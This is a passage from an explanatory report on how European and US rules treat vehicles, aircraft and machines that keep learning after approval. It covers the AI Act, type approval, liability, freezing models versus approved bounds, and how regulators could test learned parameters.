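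Monitoring after approval also has a gap. When a Swiss representative asked who would analyse data from countries that adopt the Dutch approval, RDW replied that it would contact the authorities in any country where a situation arose. ETSC argues that a software failure concerns every vehicle running the same system. A fault that appears once in each of twelve countries may look like a series of isolated events unless one authority counts them together.

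The committee used this exemption in March 2024 to approve Ford's BlueCruise, as CNA's *EU vote on Tesla's supervised self-driving system pushed back* notes. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, where there are no crossings or cyclists and so fewer situations in which a retrained model could behave unexpectedly.

### Changes approved in advance

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, directly addresses systems that keep learning. A high-risk AI system normally needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43, changes that a system learns in service do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them and their effect on performance at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

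Such a description could be short for a car's following gap. The car may learn its owner's preferred gap, but only between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds behind the car in front, or 30 to 50 metres at 20 m/s. The manufacturer tests both ends of this range and several values in between, and the assessor then knows everything the learning can do.

A description of an adapting detector would have to specify results, because the detector's parameters mean little to an assessor. It might state that the detector will never report a pedestrian more than 0.1 seconds later than the approved version would have, a delay in which a vehicle at 20 m/s travels 2 metres. That limit would be useful, but the manufacturer would need a way to meet it in untested weather. The methods for adapting perception described earlier do not guarantee this.

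Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to put measures in place against such feedback loops. The forecaster described earlier was in such a loop because it learned from drivers who had braked for its own car.

#### Why this hardly reaches cars and aircraft

None of these provisions applies directly to a type-approved car or a certified aircraft. The AI Act lists the laws on motor vehicles and civil aviation in a separate part of Annex I, and it leaves most regulation of products under those laws to the sector's own rules. When the Commission writes new rules on AI safety components for these vehicles, it must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. EASA states that its 2025 proposal responds to that section.

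Section 2 of the Act contains Article 15, on feedback loops, and the duty to write technical documentation, including a description of any predetermined changes. Article 43, which gives that description its legal effect, is in Section 5. A future vehicle rule could therefore adopt Section 2 without Section 5, and require a manufacturer to describe what its car might learn without allowing the car to learn it. The Commission could add the permission, but the Act does not require it to. EASA's proposal does not include such a permission.

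A delivery robot that is not a type-approved vehicle generally counts as machinery, which is covered by a different rule, the EU's new Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027. Under this regulation, the control system of a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must not make it act outside its defined task and movement space. A machine also may not change its own settings, even in a learning phase, if the change could create a hazard. This comes closer than the other rules to confining the effects of learning, because it limits where the machine goes and what it does, however its parameters have changed. An inspector can check the movement space of a slow robot on a mapped pavement, but this limit is less useful on a road, where a car can stay in its lane and still hit someone.

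The best-developed practice is outside transport, at the US Food and Drug Administration, which accepts plans for future changes to medical devices that contain AI. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will develop and test each one, and their likely effect on benefit and risk. It also states whether changes will be automatic and whether they will differ from one device to another. A vehicle regulator could easily copy this format. But nobody reviews a steering command that lasts a tenth of a second, whereas a doctor can often check a device's reading before acting on it.

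### Liability when a vehicle has learned something harmful

Approval doesn't determine who pays after a crash. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale affects the product.

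Under the older law, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when it released the product. That defence would have suited a case in which a car learned to follow too closely in its fourth year. The new directive removes the defence for defects that come from software, including updates, while the product remains under the manufacturer's control. Its recitals add that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. It is still unclear how courts will treat behaviour that a car learned from its owner, but a manufacturer would be unwise to rely on blaming the owner.

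Learning can also extend the period of liability. Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market. A substantial modification restarts this period for the modified product, and the recitals mention continuous learning as one possible cause of such a modification. A manufacturer whose cars changed substantially through learning every year could face claims over those changes for as long as the cars were in use.

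The directive affects record-keeping too. If a court orders a manufacturer to disclose evidence and the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. A car that overwrites its parameters as it learns destroys the evidence of what it was running when it crashed. Regular snapshots of the parameters would preserve that evidence, and they can be small. One of the driving networks described earlier adapted 30,208 parameters, which take up about 120 kilobytes at four bytes each, so an hour of snapshots at one a minute needs about 7 megabytes. A single snapshot of all 132 million of that network's parameters takes more than 500 megabytes. Learning that is confined to a small share of the parameters is therefore easier to reconstruct after a crash, even when it had a large effect on the driving.

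### Freezing the model or setting bounds

In 2017 a German government commission on the ethics of automated driving accepted vehicles that learn in operation, to the extent that the learning makes them safer (rule 18). The vehicles must also meet the safety requirements for functions relevant to controlling them. The commission recommended giving important scenarios to a neutral body, which could use them to develop common standards and acceptance tests. Rule 18 isn't law, and its condition is hard to apply because someone has to show the gain in safety before the vehicle has learned anything.

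The main argument for freezing is accountability. If all cars of a type run the same version, an authority can test the version people will use, an investigator can rerun it after a crash, and a regulator can identify it in a recall. The same correction also applies to every car. Freezing keeps the designer clearly responsible, which the FAA considers essential. The FAA does not want anyone to treat an AI system as something that could be accountable for its own behaviour.

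A frozen model can become less reliable as traffic changes, and the rules on updates tend to obscure this. Under Regulation 156, a change in the software triggers a new assessment. If the software stays the same while a new kind of electric scooter becomes common, the approval stays valid even though the detector now performs worse. The FAA's approach is better on paper, because developers have to consider the conditions an aircraft will meet over its whole life, and in-service monitoring has to detect departures from them. In-service reporting for cars is supposed to detect such changes too, but it is usually triggered by incidents.

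Approved bounds would let a vehicle adjust to some of these changes without waiting for the next release. Manufacturers would also have to state what their learning can do, which a general promise to update responsibly doesn't require. Setting such bounds seems clearly reasonable for calibration and simple local decisions, and it already happens. To get a steering controller approved, a carmaker has to show that it works with worn tyres and a slightly bent axle, and the values the car learns for these conditions are within the range the approval covers.

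Bounds can fail because manufacturers have an interest in asking for wide ones and because small permitted changes can add up. If an authority compares each version only with the one before and accepts any that is at most 2% worse, because the tests can't detect a smaller difference, then after ten versions the vehicle may be 22% worse than the one it first approved. Authorities should therefore always compare a new version with the original requirement or a fixed reference version. The equivalence test in Article 39 is suitable for this if they apply it afresh to each update. The Finnish authority, Traficom, describes the test as a comparison with the current requirements.

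### The line between calibration, perception and policy

No rule described here separates learning in calibration or perception from learning in the driving policy. Each uses some other test:

| Rule | What decides how it treats a change |
|---|---|
| FAA roadmap, EASA guidance | Whether the model changes in operation; for EASA, also how much depends on it |
| UN Regulation 156 | Whether the change affects something covered by an approval |
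| EU AI Act, Article 43 | Whether the provider described the change beforehand |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Whether the change could create a hazard or take the machine outside its task and space |
| German rule 18 | Whether learning makes the vehicle safer and meets the requirements for control |

In practice, calibration gets different treatment because engineers don't call it machine learning. EASA states that its AI guidance is not aimed at rule-based algorithms it has already certified. A Kalman filter that estimates a steering offset can go through ordinary software approval because it is fixed code with changing numbers in memory. A network that adapts on board also fits that description. The practical differences are how many numbers there are and whether anyone can test the range they might take.

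Four calibration values, each tested at ten levels, give 10,000 combinations, which a simulator can run overnight. The F-15 networks had 23 weights. Testing each at only three levels gives about 94 billion combinations, which would take about three years at a thousand simulations a second. A network with 30,208 adaptable parameters has far too many combinations to test. Somewhere between four values and a few dozen, the regulator has to switch from checking the values the learning can store to checking how it can affect the vehicle.

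EASA's assurance levels are a better basis for legal limits on learning than a line between perception and policy, because the levels depend on what happens when a function fails. As the braking example showed, an adapting detector can cause a crash even if the planner is unchanged. Collins's altitude adviser makes a decision but can do little harm. In an end-to-end network, perception and policy may not be separate at all.

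#### How a regulator could check

Checking which parameters changed is relatively easy. The manufacturer declares which memory the learning program may write to, and the authority verifies that everything else matches the approved copy, using the same kind of integrity data that Regulation 156 already requires. This would catch learning that had spread to another module, but it would not show how the changes affect the driving.

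An authority could test how learning affects driving by repeating its existing braking and lane-keeping tests with the learned outputs forced to the worst values their limits allow. If a network can remove at most 0.5 m/s² of braking, as in the earlier example, the test car would have to pass with the full 0.5 m/s² missing. The authority doesn't have to understand the network, and the result stays valid however the network changes. This method works only where the manufacturer has put a hard limit on the output.

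A limit on the planned path needs more careful wording. Suppose an adapted policy's path may differ from a frozen policy's by at most 10 centimetres. If the frozen policy replans from the car's current position each time, ten permitted shifts a second could, in the worst case, add up to a metre of sideways movement within a second. The authority should measure the difference from the lane, or from a separate run in which the frozen policy drove the whole way.

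Cars in service also need checks, because a limit that works on the test vehicle may fail on one with a faulty sensor. An authority could download the learned parameters from a random sample of cars and test them in a standard set of simulations. If all 299 cars in a sample stay within the bound, the authority can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the fleet was outside it on the day of the sample. It would have to repeat the check because the cars keep learning. European authorities can already take vehicles from the road to test whether they still conform to their approval. Extending that power to include reading and testing learned parameters would be a modest change in the law, though few authorities have staff who could run the simulations.
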